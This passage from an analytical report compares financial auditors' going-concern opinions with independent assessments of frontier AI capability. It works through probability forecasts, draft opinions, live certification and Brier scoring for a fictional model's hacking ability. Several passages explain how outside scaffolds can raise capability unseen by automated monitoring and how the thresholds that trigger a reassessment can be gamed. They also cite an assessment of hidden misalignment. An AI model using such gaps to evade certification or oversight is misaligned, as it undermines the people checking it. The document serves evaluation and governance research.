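| Probability and grade | A percentage, then a grade from a published scale | Readers need the number to check the opinion and the grade to act on it |

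The access row follows *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which treats who can use a model, and how, as a key part of its operating context. An opinion should also disclose how far the assessor relied on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this, ranging from audits that depend heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet perform an audit at either of the top two levels.

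The opinion should depend only on conditions that the developer controls and outsiders can verify. Everything else, including new methods and stolen weights, should go into the probability. METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough, so its conclusion holds only if no trend breaks. That is honest, but trend breaks have been common, and readers most want to know about those cases.

### From a forecast to a probability

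Suppose the assessor expects Heron 1's ability to double within the year, with a 90% range from no growth to a fourfold increase. These figures are invented, though they aren't far from the rough estimates for single models given earlier. The growth factor follows a *lognormal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. With A as the model's ability today, T as the threshold and m as the median growth,

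z = ln(T / (A × m)) / σ

chance of crossing = 1 − Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The spread, σ, is ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42, because the top of the 90% range is twice the median and, on a log scale, lies 1.645 standard deviations above it.

| Case | Ability today | Threshold | Growth needed | z | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 times | 1.64 | 5% |
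| Lower threshold | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 times | 0.96 | 17% |
| Tests understated ability by a factor of 1.5 | 3 hours | 8 hours | 2.7 times | 0.68 | 25% |
| Lower threshold and understated ability | 3 hours | 6 hours | 2 times | 0 | 50% |

If the tests missed one hour of the model's ability, as in the third row, the model is five times as likely to cross the eight-hour threshold. An assessor who thinks the tests were equally likely to be accurate or to miss that hour should average the two probabilities, which gives 15%.

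The other inputs also affect the result. With a median growth of 2.5 instead of 2, and the same σ, the first result would be 13%. If the growth estimate came from a calm period, the assessor should allow for a break in the trend. A 10% chance of a break that would raise the chance of a crossing to 50% changes the result from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Extending the period by three months at the same pace of growth would bring the chance to roughly 15%.

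The chance of crossing the threshold is much higher than the chance of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires people to misuse the capability and get past the safeguards. Suppose a regulator adopts the 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, and a catastrophe is possible only above the threshold. If the chance of crossing is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe after a crossing has to stay below 2%. If the chance of crossing is 25%, it has to stay below 0.4%, so the developer needs much better evidence for its safeguards.

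### Draft wording

The audit standard doesn't express material uncertainty as a percentage, but an AI opinion could. In this example, a chance below 10% of crossing the threshold means there is no material uncertainty, and a chance of 10% to 50% means there is. Above 50%, the developer has to treat the model as if it had already crossed the threshold. If there is too little evidence for an estimate, the assessor gives no opinion. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary and should be lower for worse dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Heron's developer has no safeguards ready for a model above the threshold, so nothing offsets the risk.

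For the 5% result, the assessor could write:

> **No Material Uncertainty About Future Capability**
>
> We assessed the version of Heron 1 named in the annex, which the developer will offer without access to its weights or to fine-tuning. In our tests, it completed two-hour hacking tasks half the time. We estimate a 5% chance that, between March 1, 2027 and February 29, 2028, a team of the kind described in the annex could use it to complete eight-hour tasks half the time. This estimate accounts for possible new scaffolds, cheaper computing and theft of the weights. It assumes that the developer will not train the model further or sell fine-tuning. We used evidence up to the date of this report and do not guarantee that the model will stay below that threshold. We give no opinion on other dangers.

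With the threshold at six hours, the chance is 17%. The developer's report acknowledges this, so the assessor accepts the report but changes the heading and the estimate:

> **Material Uncertainty About Future Capability**
>
> We draw attention to Section 4 of the developer's report, which states that Heron 1 may reach the six-hour threshold before February 29, 2028. We estimate the chance at 17%. The developer has no safeguards in place for a model above this threshold. This matter does not change our opinion that the developer's assessment is sound.

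In the 25% case, the threshold is eight hours again, but the assessor has found a better scaffold and disagrees with the developer's starting figure:

> **Qualified Opinion and Material Uncertainty About Future Capability**
>
> The developer's assessment is sound except for its estimate of Heron 1's present ability. The developer reports two hours, but we measured three using a scaffold that was public before our tests began. We therefore estimate a 25% chance that the model will reach the eight-hour threshold before February 29, 2028, while the developer reports 5%. A material uncertainty exists, and the developer's report does not disclose it.

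### False assurance

Critics could object that people will read "no material uncertainty" as "safe". Something similar already happens in auditing. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, reports that companies increasingly extend their going-concern assessments to 15 months or more, often because regulators and other outsiders want reassurance, and it warns auditors to consider such requests carefully. In AI, the evidence behind that reassurance would be weaker. Several experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) warned that outside audits can be flawed or biased and that pre-release tests have limited power to predict real-world effects.

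Readers will make their own forecast if a system card leaves it out. A card that reports that a model can do two-hour tasks when the threshold is eight hours already suggests a wide margin. Stating a 5% chance of reaching the threshold at least warns readers that the margin may not last.

But small probabilities add up across models. If assessors gave twenty unrelated models a 5% chance each of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one would cross it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A regulator with twenty clean opinions should expect about one crossing, yet each opinion would probably still reassure people who read it alone. Assessors can reduce this false reassurance by stating the limits of their role plainly. METR, for example, tells readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

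### Opinions that say nothing

A cautious assessor could instead hedge until the opinion is useless. Developers' statements show how easily this happens. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. No outcome could prove that statement wrong. Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

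Graded words such as "unlikely" are only a little better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses four supporting claims to argue that its models have no severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of the claims and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, then concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". The conclusion may be right, since separate pieces of evidence can reinforce each other, but without numbers a reader can't check how much they do so here.

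Requiring a percentage and permitting only a short list of conditions would leave assessors little room to hedge, but they could still find a material uncertainty in every model as a precaution. If every model gets the same warning, developers and regulators cannot tell which ones need attention, so the percentage has to differ between models for good reasons.

### Helping the wrong people

A detailed opinion could also guide attackers. If the assessor explains that Heron 1 would probably cross the threshold with a certain kind of scaffold, someone may build that scaffold.

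The assessor can publish the conclusion without explaining how to reproduce the result. None of the three drafts above describes a scaffold, and the full evidence could go to the people who need it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this split, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the complete report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that this can work in practice. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

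However, secrecy means that outsiders have to take the probability on trust. It can also protect the wrong information. Anthropic said its redactions in that assessment removed information that could help other developers move faster, which is a different purpose from keeping methods away from attackers. An opinion should state which of these two reasons applies to each omission.

Attackers can learn something even from a bare percentage, since a 25% chance makes Heron 1 look like a better target than a model at 5%. For a closed model, the developer can prepare safeguards before release, and the assessor could delay publishing the figure until the safeguards are ready. The developer of an open-weight model needs the opinion before publishing the weights.

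## Assessments that expire when the model changes

An assessor can avoid forecasting by certifying only what a model can do today and withdrawing the certificate when a stated condition fails. Someone then has to keep monitoring the model and act quickly when something changes.

### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues have worked out this approach for advanced AI. They want auditors to check each part of a company as often as it tends to change:

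| How fast it changes | Examples | How auditors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture, security | In-depth review once or twice a year |
| From time to time | Training runs, releases, post-training, incidents | Review after each event |
| Constantly | The model's responses, its configuration, how people use it | Automated monitoring that raises alerts |

One claim can depend on several rows. For example, whether the fictional Heron 1 can complete eight-hour hacking tasks depends on both its weights and what customers build around it. The weights change only when the developer trains the model further, but customers change what they build all the time.

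Under *live certification*, the auditor keeps a current record of the assumptions behind each certificate. The certificate names the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the model. It also defines which changes are *material*, meaning that they require a new evaluation. Companies tell auditors about planned changes. After a material change, the certificate automatically drops to a lower status until the auditor completes a review.

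Other industries already have similar requirements. Companies with an information-security certificate have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations that no longer meet the requirements for their approval have to seek an amendment to it. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be harder with AI, because developers may update it far more often and its behaviour can shift gradually.

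### Changes under the same name

A certificate for a named version is useful only if the name keeps referring to the same model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this by repeating one fairness audit over 13 months. In the audit, language models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

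The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same dated identifier, but its pattern of biases had changed significantly. In September 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others, and a year later it gave them €12,966 more. Facchini ran the audit only once on each date, so some of the difference could be chance, but a repeat five weeks after the second round gave almost the same gap, which makes chance less likely. The cause remains unknown because the 2025 records do not show which model actually answered.

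OpenAI and Mistral also gave only three months' notice of retirement for the models in the audit, although both had a policy of six months for generally available models. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026, and announced this in a changelog, but the responses did not reveal the redirect. Facchini therefore recommends a new audit after a redirect or retirement notice, and that users record which model answered each request.

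In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The providers choose not to offer this check. It is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents. Six of the nine also have terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage it.

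Even a frozen model can stop matching its assessment. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the grocery service Instacart that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because the pandemic changed what people bought. The researchers interviewed AI experts and concluded that changing systems need continuous assessment, but that assessors can provide it only to a limited extent. They held the interviews in 2022, so better automated testing may have eased the problem since.

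### Which changes are material

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the vague term "material change" with three kinds of trigger:

- A *capability trigger* applies when a model's scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous ability appears. The developer then has to evaluate the model again in full.
- A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change measurably. The developer has to update its documentation.
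- A *component trigger* applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as its tools, safety filters or inference budget. The developer has to disclose the change.

They give only illustrative thresholds, and warn that developers could optimise for whichever tests the rule names.

A company can also stay under a threshold by making many small changes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can call each change to an internal system immaterial, so that large gains build up without a reassessment. The same can happen with a released model. Suppose Heron 1's certificate requires a retest after any change that lengthens its two-hour time horizon by 50%. If each new scaffold lengthens the previous version's horizon by 20%, none of them triggers a retest, but after eight scaffolds the horizon is 2 × 1.2^8, or about 8.6 hours, more than four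 times the certified figure. Measuring from the certified figure instead of the previous version would trigger a retest at the third scaffold.

Another question is who has to show whether a change matters. In aviation, the standard DO-330 covers software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft systems. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a change invalidates a tool's approval by default, and the applicant must show that the approval still holds. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would catch small changes, but every new scaffold would suspend the certificate, so no certificate would last long. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting.

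### A new scaffold in month three

Heron 1 comes out on March 1, 2027, as before, but this time the assessor makes no forecast. The certificate covers only present capability and requires a full retest if anyone gets the model to four hours, which is half the threshold.

| Date | What happens | Certificate | What customers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 10 | An outsider publishes a better scaffold | Valid | Use the model as before |
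| May 24 | The auditor tries the scaffold and gets more than four hours on a small sample | Under review | Only vetted customers can start long runs |
| June 21 | The auditor finishes the full retest | Renewed, changed or withdrawn | Depends on the result |

Automated monitoring would probably miss the scaffold, because the model hasn't changed and Heron would give the same kind of answers to the same daily prompts. The component trigger does not apply either, since the developer has changed nothing. The developer cannot see customers' scaffolds, so the auditor has to search code repositories and forums for them and test the most promising. The tests need not cost much. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking run, running 20 tasks five times each would cost about $1,000. But if the scaffold's author keeps it private, the auditor may never find it.

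The auditor first reruns the full hacking tests with the new scaffold and a realistic token budget. The auditor also checks whether the developer's filters recognise the scaffold's requests, and runs a small sample of the biology tests in case the scaffold improves those results too. The auditor can leave the company's security and governance until their regular review. *R-BED* (2026) explains that continuous assurance does not mean constantly rerunning every test.

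An up-to-date safety case would help the auditor choose what to retest. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* still included among its research questions when and how developers should update such cases after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that links every safety claim to its evidence and updates the case after each round of tests. A second tool would check the evidence, and a registry would store each approved version. For Heron, the new result would undermine the claim that the model is far below eight hours, and the links would show which other claims relied on that one. But the software could not find the scaffold, so the safety case would stay out of date until somebody entered the result.

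A lower certificate status restricts a model only if a law, a contract or the developer's own policy attaches consequences to it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes making the right to operate a system depend on a valid certificate, and publishing suspensions in a public log so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. Shutting Heron down on May 24 would be the safest response, but it would cut off hospitals and schools that have nothing to do with hacking. Limiting long runs would be more targeted, but it would still hinder security teams that use them to find flaws in their own systems.

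If the retest gives five hours, the auditor can reissue the certificate with that figure, and the developer can lift the limit. If it gives nine, the auditor withdraws the certificate and the limit stays until the developer has adequate safeguards. In that case, anyone with the scaffold will have had two weeks of unrestricted access to a model above the threshold.

### Whether a release can be undone

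Two weeks of exposure may be tolerable if the developer can then end it, as developers of hosted models can. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, according to Facchini, and Anthropic then brought back Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

A withdrawal has to cover every company that serves the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. That was a routine retirement, and an emergency withdrawal would presumably go faster, but an auditor should check in advance that the developer can switch off all copies. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier harm or disable an attack program that somebody has already written with the model's help.

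However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are published, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. If Heron had been open-weight, the auditor could still have withdrawn its certificate on June 21. The withdrawal would have warned defenders and perhaps persuaded some companies to stop using the model, but attackers would have kept their copies. The same is true of stolen weights, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

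The expiry of an assessment therefore protects people only if the developer can restrict the model before it becomes dangerously capable. For a hosted model, that depends on how quickly the developer can notice a change, test it and act. Developers can't restrict an open-weight model once they have published it, so they have to base the decision to publish on a forecast of its capability.

### How long one model's certificate matters

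Restricting a hosted model also achieves less once an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

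The lag depends on the measure and the date:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives the later hacking estimate, which is for GLM-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind. A general score can hide a weakness in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an earlier Kimi model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But the Kimi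 model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

If Heron 1 is among the best closed models at hacking when it comes out in March 2027, an open-weight model of similar ability would follow between July and October, assuming a lag of 4 to 7 months. Suppose somebody writes a scaffold in December that takes Heron past the threshold. The scaffold may not work equally well with the open-weight model, but if it does, attackers can switch to that model and may save money. In AISI's tests, a long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

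By this reasoning, Heron's certificate does most to limit misuse in its first four to seven months, much less than the twelve months a going-concern judgment covers. It still matters to Heron's own customers after that. The four-to-seven-month period could be longer, since AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

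The lag between closed and open-weight models makes it more important to assess the leading open-weight models. When the first of them crosses a threshold, defenders have no more time to prepare, and its developer cannot argue that attackers already have an equivalent they can use without restrictions. The lag also gives the assessor useful evidence, because customers have been using closed models of similar ability for several months. The assessor can reasonably start the forecast from how much new scaffolds improved those closed models.

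### Combining expiry with a forecast

For a hosted model, a forecast can help set the expiry date. Suppose the auditor has measured Heron 1 at three hours and keeps the earlier growth assumptions, with a median doubling in a year. If the spread grows with the square root of time, the chance that Heron is past the eight-hour threshold is:

| Months after the assessment | Chance of being past the threshold |
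|---|---|
| 3 | Less than 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 12 | 25% |

A certificate that expires after six months would keep the chance below 2%, while one that runs for a year would be of little use without further safeguards. These figures are based on fairly smooth growth and understate the chance of a sudden jump, like the one with the May scaffold, so the certificate also needs conditions that can end it early. The developer can also use the forecast to choose which safeguards to prepare, so that it can restrict the model as soon as a condition fails.

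Medical device regulators already approve some changes in advance, on the condition that the maker follows an agreed plan. When the maker of an AI system that reads medical scans first applies for approval, it can include a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes it intends to make and how it will carry out and monitor them. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) gives the example of retraining on additional data, which needs no new approval if it follows the plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning.

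*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a way to check that an update has stayed within such a plan. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of request the update should affect. Afterwards, it runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and estimates how often their decisions differ on all other requests. The result is a certificate that this rate is at most ε, with a probability of at most α that the certificate is wrong.

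This method is better suited to checking planned updates than to detecting rare dangers. If ε is 1% and hacking makes up 0.1% of the other requests, the model's behaviour could change on every hacking request and the certificate would still be correct, so an auditor would need a separate limit for dangerous tasks. The method would also not detect a scaffold that an outsider builds around an unchanged model, because it compares two versions of a model.

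## Checking opinions against outcomes

Auditors have issued going-concern warnings for decades, so researchers can compare thousands of them with what later happened to the companies. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models. Anyone who wants to build one can learn from the audit research, partly because it shows many ways to make mistakes when scoring judgments against outcomes.

### Missed failures and false warnings

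In a *missed failure*, which researchers call a type II error, a company fails soon after an audit report that contained no warning. In a *false warning*, or type I error, the auditor warns and the company survives. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) reviews 172 papers, continuing a 2013 review by Carson and colleagues. It points out that neither is really an error, because auditing standards have never required auditors to predict which companies will survive. The auditor of Brackwell, the fictional maker of garden tools, was right to warn about its loan even if the bank later renews it.

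If a company fails without a warning from its auditor, the auditor can face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. An auditor that does give a warning also risks losing the client, because companies that survive after a warning are significantly more likely than others to change auditors.

### How often failures follow a warning

Three studies give a rough picture of how audit opinions compare with outcomes. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) matched the audit reports of publicly traded US companies with bankruptcies in the following year. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues), a report from the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, looked at the last audit reports of large UK companies that collapsed. *Accountability under pressure* (Bosman) combined data on Dutch bankruptcies with the regulator's yearly survey of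 audit firms.

| Study | Companies and period | Failures with a prior warning | Warnings without a later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papakostas and colleagues | 20,773 yearly records of US companies, 2000–2014 | 282 of 522 (54%) | 1,253 of 1,535 (82%), after one year |
| Brackley and colleagues | The 250 largest publicly traded UK companies that entered liquidation, 2010–2022 | About 25% | Not studied |
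| Bosman | Dutch companies that must have an audit, 2012–2020 | 23 of 62 (37%) | 2,503 of 2,716 (92%), after three years |

The rates differ partly because the studies count differently. If Bosman's period is cut from three years to one, the share of false warnings rises from 92% to 99%, because only 20 of the 2,716 companies went bankrupt in the first year, compared with 103 in the second and 90 in the third. But the first year starts at the date of the accounts. Among the failing companies that published accounts for their final year, the average delay was 295 days, so most of the year had passed before anyone could read the auditor's report. The IAASB dealt with the same problem by moving the start of the look-forward period to the approval of the accounts.

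The choice of denominator matters even more, because it can make the same record look terrible or excellent. Bosman found 39 companies that received an audit report without a warning and went bankrupt within a year of the date of their accounts. Their reports make up 63% of the 62 audit reports available for the year before a bankruptcy, but 0.03% of the roughly 138,000 Dutch audit reports known to contain no warning.

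The 62 reports cover only a small part of the 572 bankruptcies in the sample, because most companies never filed an audit report for their final year. Deloitte privately warned managers at the clothing company Mexx of the danger in June 2014, more than eight months before the bankruptcy, but only unaudited accounts for 2013 then appeared in the public register. A record of only published opinions can therefore miss warnings that auditors gave privately.

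A different limitation of the Sheffield study is that it sampled only companies that failed, so an auditor who warned about every client would have had a perfect score. ICAEW complained that the study neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to halt audit reforms. Neither point changes the figures, and auditors seem to have missed some failures they could have caught. Only 26 of the 66 companies that owed more than they owned got a warning, including 20 of the 39 that had also made a loss.

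Brackley and colleagues report that KPMG warned about roughly 38% of its clients that collapsed, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. But over 40% of Deloitte's failed clients had reported more liabilities than assets, compared with 24% of EY's, so Deloitte had a larger share of obvious cases. Similarly, an AI assessor who mostly judges models far below a threshold would have an easier job than one who judges models close to it, so a fair comparison of assessors has to allow for the difficulty of their cases.

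### Auditors and statistical models

Comparing auditors with a simple statistical model on the same companies is one way to allow for difficulty. *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutiérrez Caro, 2020) reports such a test on data from 1996 to 2015. Going-concern opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, such as debt compared with assets, but the two did not pick out exactly the same companies. Adding the opinions to a model that already used ratios and market data increased the number of defaults it predicted by 4.4%, without more false alarms.

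Auditors also seem to overlook some public information. According to *Social media firm distress and going concern opinions*, pessimistic posts about a company strongly predict its failure but have little connection with the auditor's opinion.

For an AI opinion, the simple formula could be a trend line plus an average allowance for later enhancements. An assessor who can see the developer's plans and unpublished tests should do better than the formula. If the assessor doesn't, readers could use the formula and save the cost of the opinion.

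### Why rare failures produce many false warnings

Suppose auditors examine 10,000 companies, and 100 of them fail within the year. The auditors warn about 300 companies, including 50 of those that fail:

| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| No warning | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The auditors warned about half of the companies that failed and only 2.5% of those that survived. But because 99 companies survived for every one that failed, five in six of the warnings were false.

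If 1,000 of the 10,000 companies failed and the auditors were just as good at telling which ones would fail, they would catch 500 failures and give about 227 false warnings. The share of warnings that were false would drop from 83% to 31% only because more companies failed.

The warnings in the table are also more useful to lenders than they look. A company with a warning has a 17% chance of failing, compared with about 0.5% for one without, so it is 32 times as likely to fail. An auditor who never warned anyone would be right about 99% of companies, compared with 97% for the auditors in the table, but would not help lenders tell which companies are more likely to fail.

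The same arithmetic applies to AI. One draft opinion for the fictional model Heron 1 warns of a material uncertainty because the model has a 17% chance of crossing its threshold. If that figure is right, about five out of six such models will stay below the threshold, and critics will be able to call those warnings false.

### Whether a warning causes failure

A going-concern warning could cause the failure it describes. Lenders may withdraw credit or charge more for it, and customers may move to a competitor. If so, some warnings count as accurate only because the auditor gave them.

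In the US data, 18% of companies with a going-concern warning went bankrupt within a year, compared with about 1% of the others. These figures don't show whether the warnings contributed to the bankruptcies. Auditors read confidential documents and talk to managers, so they may know which companies are in the worst trouble. In *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, Gleason, Nagle and colleagues found that companies that had received a warning went bankrupt more often than other distressed companies that had not, and they interpret the difference as a self-fulfilling effect. Auditors' private knowledge could explain at least part of that difference too.

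Nobody can observe what auditors know privately, so Papakostas and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about it. For each one, they estimated how much a warning increases the chance of bankruptcy for the average company:

| Assumed private information | Increase in the chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Very little | 10 percentage points |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 points |
| A lot | 0.7 points |
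| A lot, and mostly bad news | 0.3 points |

"Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?" concludes that auditors' going-concern warnings do cause some bankruptcies under plausible assumptions. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the highest estimate is more than thirty times the lowest. The finding that warnings cause bankruptcies rather than prevent them is less informative than it seems, because the method assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely. It therefore could not have detected companies that survived because a warning led managers to renegotiate their loans in time.

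Bosman doubts that the effect is large, since 92% of Dutch companies with a warning did not go bankrupt within three years. At most 213 of the 2,716 warnings, or 8%, can therefore have caused a bankruptcy in that time, but this doesn't show how many of the 213 companies would have failed anyway. Warnings could be harmless to most companies and still cause a good share of the bankruptcies that follow them.

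Even the fear that a warning will cause the failure it predicts can distort the record. *Going-concern judgments* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played auditors and clients. When a warning could itself cause failure, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched auditors more often, especially when the evidence predicted survival poorly. An AI assessor whose warning could stop a developer's product launch would face similar pressure.

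### When a warning prevents the outcome

In AI, a warning is more likely to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose the assessor gives Heron 1 a 25% chance of reaching the eight-hour threshold for hacking. The developer responds by limiting long runs, improving its filters and checking customers' identities. A year later, nobody has used Heron in a serious attack. Critics could call the warning a false alarm and the developer could call it a success, but the absence of an attack doesn't show who is right.

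The solution is to score capability and harm separately. Heron's safeguards don't change what its weights can do, so at the end of the year a tester can run the original weights without the filters and see whether they reach eight hours. The result doesn't depend on how well the developer protected the model during the year. Some independent evaluators could do this with the access that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to give them.

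| Did the model cross the threshold in the retest? | Did serious harm occur? | What it means for the capability forecast | What it means for the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The predicted event happened | They worked, or nobody seriously tried to get past them |
| Yes | Yes | The predicted event happened | They probably failed |
| No | No | The predicted event did not happen | The year says little about them |
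| No | Yes | The retest may have missed something | Investigators need to find out how the harm occurred |

An assessor who also wants to forecast harm should give a second probability, such as the chance of a serious attack if Heron crosses the threshold and the developer has installed the planned safeguards. That forecast can be scored only for models that meet both conditions. Few will, and serious attacks should be rare, so a track record for these forecasts would take a very long time to build. Direct attempts to break the safeguards will give more evidence in the meantime.

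The separation isn't perfect. A warning might persuade the developer to cancel an agent product that would have taught outsiders how to build better scaffolds for Heron. It could also attract people who want to prove the model is dangerous, and their work would make the forecast come true. A retest with a fixed budget limits both effects, because the tester looks for the best methods however much attention the model has received. But the tester can't try scaffolds that the warning kept people from writing.

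### The Brier score

To score a probability, a reviewer needs a rule that rewards the assessor for being close. The best-known rule is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the assessor gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose an assessor has given opinions on four models, and only the fourth crosses its threshold:

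| Model | Stated chance | Crossed? | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² | 0.0025 |
| B | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² | 0.0025 |
| C | 20% | No | (0.20 − 0)² | 0.0400 |
| D | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² | 0.1600 |
| Average | | | | 0.051 |

An assessor who gave every model a 25% chance would have been right about the overall rate, since one model in four crossed. But that assessor would have scored 0.188, because using the same figure for every model doesn't distinguish model D from model A.

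The rule also rewards honesty. An assessor who believes the chance is 25% and reports 25% has an expected score of about 0.19. Reporting 5% to please the developer worsens the expected score to about 0.23, and exaggerating the danger would worsen it too.

With rare events, however, almost everyone gets a good score. In the example with 10,000 companies, a forecaster who gave each company a 1% chance of failing would score 0.0099. One who gave 17% to companies with an auditor's warning and 0.5% to the rest would score 0.0091, which is only 8% better, although companies with warnings were 32 times as likely to fail. A Brier score of 0.01 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple formula on the same set of models.

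### Twenty opinions without a breach

Suppose an assessor gives each of twenty models a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, and after a year none has crossed. This is weak evidence that 5% was right, though the assessor will probably present it as proof of good judgment. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of no crossings is 36% (0.95^20) when the true risk is 5% per model, 19% when it is 8%, and 4% when it is 15%. The clean record therefore counts against 15% but is quite compatible with 8%. Even a true risk of almost 14% would produce twenty clean results one time in twenty.

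The record is also hard to interpret if some models do cross:

| Models that cross, out of twenty | Chance if the true risk is 5% | Chance if the true risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4% |
| One | 38% | 14% |
| Two | 19% | 23% |
| Three or more | 8% | 60% |

One crossing is the most likely result when an assessor's figures are exactly right, so a newspaper would be wrong to report it as a failed opinion. Two crossings are about equally likely at either level of risk, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from them about which level is correct. Three crossings would be a reason to look closely at the assessor's methods.

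Distinguishing a true risk of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable reliability would take about 150 opinions. The drafters of the EU's Code expected its strictest duties to cover at most fifteen companies. If fifteen companies each obtained two opinions a year, collecting 150 would take five years, and several generations of models would have been replaced by then.

The outcomes are not independent, and the errors that matter most tend to occur together, as they have in past capability forecasts. All twenty models may stay below their thresholds in a quiet year, while six might cross at once in a year with an advance like reasoning training. Twenty clean results from the same quiet year may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

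### Questions that resolve more often

A partial remedy is to ask about smaller steps as well as the threshold. With the growth assumptions used for the first Heron 1 opinion, in which its ability is expected to double from two hours within the year, the assessor could answer four questions instead of one. Suppose the retest then gives five hours:

| Will Heron 1 reach this level by February 29, 2028? | Stated chance | Result | Brier score |
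|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| 4 hours | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 6 hours | 17% | No | 0.03 |
| 8 hours | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The eight-hour question alone would have shown only that Heron did not reach eight hours. The other questions show that Heron improved somewhat more than the assessor expected. If five out of ten similar models reached six hours when the assessor had given each a 17% chance, the growth estimate would almost certainly be too low, even if none of them reached eight. If the 17% estimate were right and the outcomes were independent, five or more models would reach six hours less than 2% of the time. The assessor could then correct the method before a model crossed a threshold.

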